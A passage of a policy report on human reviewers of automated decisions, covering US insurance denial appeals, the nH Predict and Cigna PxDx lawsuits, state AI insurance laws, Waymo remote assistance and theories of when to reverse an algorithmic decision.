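# Human reviewers and mediators of automated decisions in insurance denials and self-driving car incidents

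## Automated decisions and the people who can review or reverse them

An automated decision system is software whose output largely or entirely determines what happens to a person or a vehicle. Health insurers use such systems to approve, price and refuse claims, and a self-driving car uses one to steer and brake without a human driver. Some people check these decisions before they take effect or reconsider them when someone complains. Others work out what went wrong and who pays after harm occurs. A reviewer is any person with a formal role in checking an automated decision, whatever their job title. An override is a human act that replaces the system's output with a different outcome.

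In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder when software from NaviHealth estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that June show that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained records in which a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day figure two days before the denial, while arguing that Walter had recovered enough to lose her cover. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars. The ruling took more than a year, during which she spent down her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. NaviHealth says its tool guides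 care planning and plays no part in coverage decisions. Even if so, a prediction can largely decide a case if the people who read it adopt its answer.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. Its software sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus's extended stop arms. There was no crash, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

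A person took part in both decisions before they took effect, and their involvement appears to have made things worse or at least no better. Walter had another chance because a judge could review her case, but nobody could review the car's manoeuvre until it was over.

### From a request for cover to an external review

An American health insurer can refuse to pay before, during or after treatment. In prior authorisation, it decides before treatment whether to provide cover. In concurrent review, it decides while the patient is still receiving care, which is when Walter lost her cover. In claims review, it decides after treatment whether to pay and how much. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research organisation KFF, describes these stages and notes that insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals.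 Newer tools learn from past claims to predict the coverage decision. In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% reported using AI or machine learning for some part of their work, which could be anything from disease management to prior authorisation.

Many refusals are based on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient clinically needs the treatment under the terms of the plan. Others are administrative, such as when the plan excludes the service or the person's cover has lapsed. The law requires a clinician to review medical necessity refusals far more often than administrative ones. In Medicare Advantage, the version of the federal Medicare programme that private insurers run for older and disabled people, a plan that expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise review the case. The federal rule,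 which FindLaw's *Organization determinations* reproduces, also requires this reviewer to hold a current licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria, but it does not require such a review for approvals.

After a denial, the patient has to act. CMS's *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2025), a training guide from the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the deadlines for private insurance outside Medicare. The insurer must answer a request for prior authorisation within 15 days and decide a claim for care already given within 30 days. In urgent cases, it must decide within 72 hours. The insurer must give specific reasons for a denial and identify the standard it applied, and the patient can ask for its internal criteria free of charge.

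The patient then has 180 days to file an internal appeal, a request that the insurer reconsider its denial. An authorised representative or a state consumer assistance programme can file it instead. The insurer must answer within 30 days for care not yet received, 60 days for care already received, and 72 hours for urgent appeals. Although the insurer is judging its own decision, the person who decides must have no conflict of interest, and the patient may see the evidence and respond to it.

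If the insurer upholds its denial, the patient can request external review, in which an independent review organisation reconsiders the decision. States must allow at least four months for the request. The organisation, chosen at random, by rotation or by another impartial method, has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours when a delay would endanger the patient. In urgent cases the patient can start the internal appeal and the external review at the same time. The patient can also seek external review without completing the internal appeal if the insurer has seriously failed to follow procedure.

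The external reviewer's decision binds both the insurer and the patient, but the reviewer can consider only certain disputes. Under the federal process, these include disputes about medical judgement, such as whether a treatment is necessary or which level of care is right, as well as retroactive cancellations and certain billing protections. The reviewer cannot decide a dispute that is only about the wording of the contract. If a plan excludes a treatment outright, the patient therefore cannot use external review to challenge the denial, even with a strong clinical case.

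Medicare Advantage patients follow a different route. In an ordinary appeal, the plan first reconsiders its denial. If it upholds the denial, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask, as the flow chart in CMS's *Medicare Managed Care* shows. Further appeals can reach a judge. Patients in a nursing facility whose cover is about to end can use a faster procedure. *Fast appeals*, Medicare's guide for patients, says they must receive notice at least two days before cover stops and must appeal by noon on the day before it stops. A patient who receives notice on Monday that cover will stop on Wednesday has until noon on Tuesday to appeal. A quality improvement organisation, which is an outside contractor, then asks for the patient's reasons, reads the records and decides by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs.

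A patient who requests a QIO review on time skips the plan's own reconsideration, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. A patient who misses the noon deadline can still ask the plan to reconsider, but the plan then covers care after the stop date only if the patient wins.

### From a driving decision to a settled claim

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It steers, brakes, monitors the road and responds to what appears there, which engineers call the dynamic driving task. Humans check almost none of its decisions, because it makes them continuously while the car is moving.

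The exception is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its own operation and gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends an agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video before answering. In harder situations, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path. The software checks this advice against its own sensor data, keeps control throughout and may still stop the car. If the car cannot resume, a roadside crew collects it.

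California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state motor vehicle department's rule text, separates remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant supplies advice or revised goals and can prompt the vehicle to come to a safe stop, while a remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. Guidance from the AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, likewise describes remote assistance as suggestions or recommendations without direct control. Under these definitions, the remote assistant does not override the vehicle. The Austin answer shows that this may mean little in practice, since the stopped car went after a person supplied one word.

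The request for help also has to come from the car. Waymo's remote agents do not watch vehicles continuously, and in February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Uncertainty can prompt the system to send a request, but a misreading of the road made with high confidence would not, so no agent will know of the mistake until something else reveals it.

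The next step depends on whether the incident is a violation or a crash. Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic offence, and the company has 72 hours to respond, as the law blog Inside Global Tech reports. The California DMV may also impose restrictions for public safety, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

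A serious crash can bring in federal investigators, but they do not decide who must pay. Under the governing regulation, in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, an NTSB inquiry is a fact-finding proceeding with no adverse parties and does not determine rights, liabilities or blame. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions on probable cause out of court. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, written for aircraft owners and pilots, defends this exclusion by arguing that the board's process lacks the safeguards that give every interested party a voice in court. The companies, insurers and injured people therefore negotiate fault themselves, with or without a mediator, or a court decides it. An arbitrator may decide instead if the parties have agreed to one, as a passenger may have done by accepting a ride service's terms.

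### Who may change what

The clinician who signs off on a denial works for the insurer or its contractor and acts before the patient hears anything. An appeal reviewer also works within the insurer's process, but reviews a decision the insurer has already announced. An external reviewer does similar clinical work outside the insurer and can make a decision that binds it. All three can replace a refusal with an approval.

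Ombudsmen independently investigate complaints against companies or public bodies, and their powers vary widely. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints about insurers and banks, decides what is "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances and can rule against a company that has stayed within the law. MoneySavingExpert (2026) reports planned changes to that test, which still needed legislation in March 2026. A ruling legally binds the company if the consumer accepts it. From April 2026, the service could require a firm to pay up to £455,000 over conduct since April 2019.

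A mediator cannot impose a decision. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty on settlements in international commercial disputes, defines the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Morris-Sharma, in a recorded lecture on the treaty, contrasts this with arbitration, where a third party imposes a decision on the people in dispute. The parties agree to accept the ruling of the arbitrator, a private decision-maker, as binding. They often make this agreement years before the dispute, so a person may learn of it only after an injury.

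In everyday usage, people say a human "mediates" an automated decision when they mean an appeals officer who can reverse it or an ombudsman who can order payment. From here on, this report uses "mediator" only for a neutral person who helps the parties settle but cannot impose a result, and uses other terms for anyone with the power to change the outcome.

France's insurance mediator fits the narrow definition, although the office does more than carry messages between the two sides. Under its published rules, it proposes its own solution, which each side may accept or refuse. La Médiation de l'Assurance's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists 10,134 disputes resolved in 2024, including 3,641 amicable settlements, with an outcome wholly or partly in the claimant's favour in 55% of cases. These are the office's own figures and cover all types of insurance, but they suggest that a mediator can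 have influence without binding power.

The table sets the roles side by side. Its entries for health insurance follow American rules, and the ombudsman is the British one.

| Role | Who starts the review | When it happens | What the person may change | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who signs off a denial | The insurer, when it expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Before the denial goes out | The proposed refusal | The insurer, and the patient unless an appeal succeeds |
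| Appeal reviewer | The patient or a representative | After the denial | The insurer's own decision, in whole or in part | The insurer; the patient can usually go further |
| External reviewer | The patient; in ordinary Medicare Advantage appeals, the plan must forward the case | After the internal appeal, or at once in urgent cases and nursing-facility cut-offs | A denial that rests on medical judgement | Insurer and patient in private plans; Medicare patients can appeal further |
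| Ombudsman | The customer | After a complaint to the company | The company's treatment of the customer, including payment up to a limit | The company, once the customer accepts |
| Mediator | One or both parties | At any point in a dispute | Nothing directly; the parties write their own terms or accept a proposal | Nobody, until the parties agree |
| Arbitrator | A party, under an agreement to arbitrate | After a dispute arises | Who is liable, and for how much | The parties to the agreement |
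| Remote assistant | The ADS | During the trip | The information or suggested path before the ADS | Nobody; the ADS may reject the advice |
| Crash investigator | The investigating agency | After a crash or dangerous incident | Nothing in the parties' claims; may recommend safety changes | Nobody |

The first column of answers relates to contestability, which is how far an affected person can challenge a decision and have it corrected. A patient can start most of the insurance reviews, but a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi can't start any of the reviews that happen while the car is still deciding what to do, and may not know that a remote assistant exists.

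### What a reviewer can still undo

A reviewer can reverse a denial of cover months after the insurer issued it. Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and went into a Wisconsin nursing home under doctor's orders to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. As Ross and Herman recount, software predicted a stay of 15 days, and her insurer stopped paying a few days after that period ended, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost her appeals to the insurer and then to an outside contractor. Her family kept her in the home anyway, and the bill grew to almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that her care should be paid for in full. Because the harm to Millam was mainly a debt, the late ruling repaired most of it.

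*Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes an 82-year-old Connecticut woman, "Mrs. S", who entered a nursing facility with a broken leg and multiple sclerosis. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks there, but her first termination notice came after seven days. She appealed it and five more over the next six weeks, spending about 20 hours a week on the appeals while she developed serious pressure wounds. After the last denial she gave up and left. The wounds worsened and surgeons amputated her leg, which no later appeal decision could reverse. A single case cannot establish that longer cover would have saved the leg, and the account comes from an advocacy group that represents such patients.

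A denial can thus be reversed, but its effects may not be, and the appeal procedure itself can turn a reversible case into an irreversible one. Under the Medicare Advantage rule that FindLaw reproduces, a patient who leaves the facility on or before the stop date loses the right to a fast appeal over those services, while one who stays risks having to pay for them. The problem is worse for people near the end of life. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of a palliative care hospital in New York, told Ross and Herman that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary," describing patients with three months to live who faced appeals lasting up to two and a half years.

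No part of a collision can be reversed. After a car has hit someone, a court can award damages, a regulator can restrict the fleet, and an investigator can recommend changes to protect other people in future. These measures are useful, but they don't change the decision that caused the injury. An override can prevent the harm only if it comes before the car moves or while it can still stop.

The power to stop matters in driving because a car that stops and waits gives a person time to look before the car moves again. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The near equivalent in insurance is to keep paying during the appeal. CMS's guide tells private plans to do this when they have approved a continuing course of treatment and then want to cut it short. In a Medicare Advantage nursing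 stay, however, coverage ends on the date in the notice unless the independent reviewer reverses the plan's decision.

Pausing a car or a denial can also cause problems. A stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance, and California now requires companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. An insurer that pays throughout an appeal will sometimes pay for days the patient did not need, and Ross and Herman acknowledge that some nursing homes long padded their profits by keeping patients as long as possible. These problems are usually smaller and easier to repair than an amputation or a collision, which is a good reason to prefer the pause when the evidence is unclear. But they fall on the company, which generally designs the process.

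In either field, a reviewer's formal title does not show what authority the person has, on what grounds they should use it, or with what results. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarises an article by the health law scholar Michelle Mello and three colleagues, who warn that insurers' human reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check a machine's recommendation properly, whatever their formal authority. Tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on who is at home to help, so a reviewer who sees only the same data may have no reason to disagree with the estimate. Mello and her colleagues found no public data that would show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse.

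## Human sign-off on insurance denials

When an American insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, the refusal usually carries a clinician's name. The patient can see who approved the decision, but the letter can look exactly the same if that person was rubber-stamping, which means approving a decision without enough time, information or authority to reach a different one.

To overrule a proposed denial, a reviewer has to notice that it is wrong and then act. To notice the error, the reviewer needs time with the case, access to the patient's file and the competence to judge what it contains. To act on it, the reviewer needs the freedom to disagree with the system's output and an employer that does not punish disagreement through pay, ratings or dismissal. A signature counts as review only if all five conditions hold. For example, a specialist who has enough time but no file can do little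 except agree with the software. Even when all five hold, a reviewer may still make mistakes or defer to the machine out of habit.

In his 2019 article *Liable, but Not in Control?*, technology policy researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for effectively automated systems in which people only rubber-stamp the output. His concern was partly legal, because rules written for fully automated decisions stop applying once a person takes part. A company can therefore escape those rules by having someone sign off on its decisions, even if that person never changes one.

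### Cigna's PxDx and the time a signature takes

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in the autumn of 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. One of the company's medical directors had signed the denial letter. According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum, another news organisation, the same director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

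The claim had gone through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, each paired with the diagnoses for which it will pay. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and flags any mismatch as a proposed denial. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

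Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of physician time, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. At one minute per claim, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours, fifty times the recorded total. At ten minutes per claim, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or nearly 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have allowed about ten seconds per claim if that doctor had worked full-time on nothing else.

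The shortage of time was part of the design. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim individually cost more than paying it. Former executives estimated that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. An ordinary review of each claim would have cost more than the denial saved. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

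Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. When reporters asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said this was incorrect and declined to elaborate. It also pointed out that PxDx reviews happen after the patient has been treated. This limits the direct harm to a bill, but the reviews still lack adequate time and the patient's file. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and made no finding against the company.

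Van Terheyden's appeal shows that giving a reviewer the patient's file is not enough to ensure a sound decision. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial because they contained no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor may have lacked the competence to see that the reasoning was circular, or may have seen it and felt bound by the company's criteria, and an outsider cannot tell which.

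### UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the freedom to disagree

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, produced the 16.6-day estimate in Frances Walter's case. UnitedHealth Group has owned NaviHealth since May 2020. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates how much function a patient in a nursing facility will regain, how long the stay will last, how intensive the therapy will be, how much help the patient will need on leaving, and how likely the patient is to return to hospital. It also estimates where similar patients went when they were discharged.

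According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work directly with patients and facilities. They can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of company training. Only these doctors deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's clinical information "without relying on nH Predict". If this account is accurate, the arrangement meets the conditions on competence and access to the file. It also puts the safeguard in the right place, because approval is the easier decision for a junior employee. However, the staffing and training figures do not show how long a doctor spends on each case.

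According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue, although UnitedHealth says the final schedule rests on their clinical judgement. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore face a decision about ending cover sooner than a similar patient with a longer predicted stay, even if no doctor cites the prediction as a reason.

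Families of several patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. UnitedHealth admits the fractures, the appeals on Lokken's behalf and the end of his coverage, but denies that the tool decided his case or anyone else's.

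The table compares the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) with the company's memorandum and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). No court has ruled on any of these points.

| Subject | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends cover | The tool does, in place of doctors, by comparing the patient with a database of six million others | Physician medical directors do; the tool helps staff and families plan care |
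| Targets | Managers aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days | Denied |
| Discipline | The company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the prediction | Denied |
| Individual needs | The tool's recommendations are generic and take no account of the patient's own circumstances | Denied; directors review each patient's clinical information |
| Openness | Staff refused to give patients and doctors the tool's reports, calling them proprietary | Denied |

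The rows on targets and discipline concern the last two conditions and matter most here. A coordinator who has the file, the training and enough time will still hesitate to extend a stay if doing so means missing a performance target. STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, found the 1% target in naviHealth's internal documents, so it did not originate with the plaintiffs' lawyers. UnitedHealth's answer to the complaint denies the whole paragraph about the target, which also alleges improper intent and dismissals, without specifying which parts it disputes. Walter's case is also hard to reconcile with the assurance that medical directors do not rely on the tool, because one of them cited its figure two days before her denial, though this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The complaint's best-known claim, a 90% error rate, is based on reversals among the few denials that patients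 appealed, so it does not measure how often the tool is wrong.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaces them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. Both depend on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care, so the remaining dispute is about whether those people actually made the decisions.

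In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that could answer this. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, on the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The magistrate judge expressly postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

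The order cites a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the company took on a new contractor and a new tool at the same time, it is unclear from this figure how much of the increase came from the software and how much from the people using it.

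A trial is at least a year away. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and required the case to be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. A later *Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), dated 1 September, postponed the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and required both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the timetable. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action, according to Potter.

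The case against Cigna in California has followed a similar course. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, when directors took no real part. Three plaintiffs lost their PxDx claims early in the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted a Cigna medical officer's statement that the system had not handled their denials. Patients who sue over an automated process may not know whether it handled their claim, because only the insurer has the record. The remaining claims are in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), from August, records a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

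### What the law asks of the person who signs

Medicare Advantage has the most direct federal rule. According to KFF, regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar a plan from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. The guidance gives an example very close to nH Predict: a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care in a nursing facility, and the plan must reassess the patient first. Because a qualified professional must also review such denials, the rules require a competent reviewer and, in effect, a review of the patient's file. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules do not require plans to have any process for making sure they meet these standards. Medicaid's rules for private plans are even less detailed. They require "an individual"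 with appropriate expertise to make the denial and do not mention AI.

States have gone further, and by 28 April 2026 at least nine had passed laws on AI in insurers' coverage reviews: Alabama, Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Many of these laws bar insurers from letting software alone decide that care is unnecessary. The table gives the dates and a notable provision for the six states that acted first.

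| State | In force from | Notable provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1 January 2025 | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| California | 1 January 2025 | Insurers must periodically assess and revise their AI tools for accuracy |
| Texas | 1 September 2025 | The insurance commissioner may inspect automated decision systems at any time |
| Maryland | 1 October 2025 | Insurers may not use patient data beyond its intended purpose |
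| Nebraska | 1 January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity |
| Arizona | 1 July 2026 | A medical director must review each such denial individually and use independent judgement |

At least 25 states, including some that also have such laws, have issued guidance reminding insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI and that regulators may ask for testing and audit records. The guidance is based on a model text from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the regulators' association.

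In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects that most of the state legislation requires a human to sign off on what the software proposes but does not specify what signing off involves or how to determine how much review is enough. He also says that people tend over time to approve whatever a computer suggests.

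The five conditions make his objection more specific. Illinois regulates competence. Alabama requires AI tools to take account of the patient's clinical history, which improves the information behind a recommendation. Arizona comes closest to describing the review itself. But none of the provisions that KFF describes sets a minimum time per case, limits a reviewer's caseload or protects reviewers who often disagree with the software. A doctor who clicks through fifty denials in ten seconds is still a human decision-maker, so an insurer could argue that its software was not the "sole" decision-maker.

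Legal definitions of AI leave a second gap. In its court papers, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm", and its chief executive, David Cordani, told a congressional committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". A list of approved pairings may well fall outside some of these definitions, though patients have as much reason to want a doctor to check its results as an AI's. Older, more general laws can sometimes apply to such systems. The US Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for denying claims in bulk without judging each one, and the company settled by paying into a fund for the affected patients.

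Mello and colleagues call the present arrangement a "toothless human-in-the-loop" and warn that a summary written by AI can give a doctor a preconceived idea of the right answer. They argue that insurers should have to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. Insurers would lose some of the time that the software saves, which Mello and colleagues accept. I would add a published caseload figure, because regulators could check it without reading any files.

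### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has long required prior authorisation for only a few services. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction) model extends this requirement to more services in six states, where technology companies under contract review requests using AI. Under the terms CMS published in 2025, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the companies earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent.

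That payment method makes the fifth condition harder to meet. Even if a company in the pilot never disciplines a doctor for approving a request, it earns more as the value of the care it denies rises, and it chooses which doctors to employ and how to assess them. Private insurers also gain from denials because they keep the money they don't spend on care. In WISeR, the government has put this incentive into its contracts with the companies that review the requests.

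### The insurers' case, and who gets to make the rules

Insurers have a good argument for automating approvals. They approve most prior authorisation requests, and a patient whose request plainly meets the criteria gains nothing by waiting for a doctor to confirm it. Mello and colleagues agree that software could clear these cases quickly and leave medical reviewers more time for the difficult ones. In a 2024 survey of large insurers, 37% reported using AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims. In February 2026, Optum, a UnitedHealth company, promoted its new prior authorisation technology largely by promising faster approvals.

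The argument for automating refusals is weaker. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx stopped payment for unneeded or even harmful care, that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone gains when health costs fall. Some of the refused claims surely were for unnecessary tests. But refusals need more checking than approvals, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal falls on a patient who may not know how to contest it. If software approves the easy requests, every request that reaches a doctor is already marked as one the software would not approve. Mello and colleagues want the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly mark a request in this way.

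In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorisation denials that involve clinical questions. The pledge is voluntary and, as KFF describes it, covers decisions made before treatment, so it would not apply to PxDx denials, which come afterwards. It also leaves Schwarcz's question unanswered, because a review of any length would satisfy it.

Insurers would rather have one national standard than a different law in each state. AHIP, their main trade group, has called for a "consistent, national approach", and Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, argues that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from patients. The Trump administration has made a similar argument. A December 2025 executive order set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed withholding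 some federal funds from states with "excessive" regulation. In 2026, the administration went further and asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws with federal law.

The order alone may have little effect. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to pre-empt state law generally belongs to Congress, which had twice considered and declined to bar states from regulating AI, and that a challenge to the order would probably succeed. Legislation would be a more serious threat. The administration's proposal would spare general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, but it does not mention insurance reviews, so a law like Illinois's could be either spared or pre-empted.

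States generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through an employer. Federal law entitles those workers to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but as of May 2026 no federal guidance had explained what that phrase requires when software proposes a denial and a doctor signs it.

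## What justifies reversing an automated decision

A reviewer who has the time, the file, the training and the freedom to disagree still needs to know when disagreement is justified. Patients and their doctors also need to know this so they can decide what to give the reviewer. Most of the theoretical work uses examples from loans, hiring and criminal sentencing, but much of it also applies to insurance.

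### Starting a review and overturning a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so warrants a review of the decision. It meets the overturning standard if it is enough to justify replacing the decision with a different one.

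The standard for triggering a review should be lower than the standard for reversing a decision, partly because the insurer holds most of the evidence at the start. A patient who had to prove a denial wrong before anyone reopened it would need the findings of a review to get one. An unnecessary review also does less harm than an unnecessary reversal. Suppose a review costs $300 and catches every error, and a wrongful denial costs the patient $6,000. The review is worth its cost once the chance of error passes 5%, but a 5% chance of error doesn't justify reversing the denial.

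For a $350 bill like Nick van Terheyden's, the same review would be worth its cost only if the chance of error were above 86%. But paying such a bill costs little more than checking it, so the calculation supports paying without a review as much as refusing without one.

American patients only have to ask for an internal appeal to get one, but this doesn't help those who never ask. Cigna expected 95% of patients with PxDx denials not to appeal. Some reviews therefore need to start without a request from the patient.

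### Three decisions that can come apart

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the most precise account of when a decision should be reversed. It assumes that a decision-maker cares about something it cannot observe directly. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a health plan, on this view, wants to pay for nursing care for patients who need it. Let y = 1 if a patient needs further care in a facility, and y = 0 if she does not. The framework distinguishes three decisions.

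| Decision | Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in fact | Cover if y = 1 | Whether the patient really needs the care |
| Correct on the features | Cover if p(x) > t | The true values x of the features the insurer uses, the true probability p(x) that a patient with those features needs care, and the threshold t |
| Actually made | Cover if m(r) > t | The values r in the insurer's record, the model's estimate m(r), and the same threshold |

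The threshold t represents how much risk of error the insurer accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively" contestable if it differs from the factually correct decision, and "epistemically" contestable if it differs from the decision that is correct given the features. Neither term implies that the insurer's aims are good.

A denial can be correct given a patient's features and still refuse care the patient needs. Suppose 100 patients each have features that give them a true probability of 0.30 of needing the care, and the insurer's threshold for approval is 0.50. The insurer refuses all 100, which is correct given their features, but about 30 of them need the care.

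Choosing the threshold is a value judgement. A threshold of 0.50 implies that wrongly refusing a stay is as bad as covering an unnecessary one. An insurer that considered wrongful refusal three times as bad would set the threshold at 0.25 and cover all 100 patients.

The grounds for reversal are easier to compare in a hypothetical case. Ruth, who is 80, is in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. Her insurer's model estimates a 0.30 probability that she needs more care there. This is below the threshold of 0.50, so the insurer refuses to pay for it.

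### Why an explanation of the model is rarely enough

Ruth might first ask for an explanation of the model's output. Researchers have developed several methods for producing one:

- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.
- LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, tests the model on inputs near the case and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula indicates which features push the estimate up or down.
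- An Anchor is a rule about a few features that almost always produces the same decision in similar cases.

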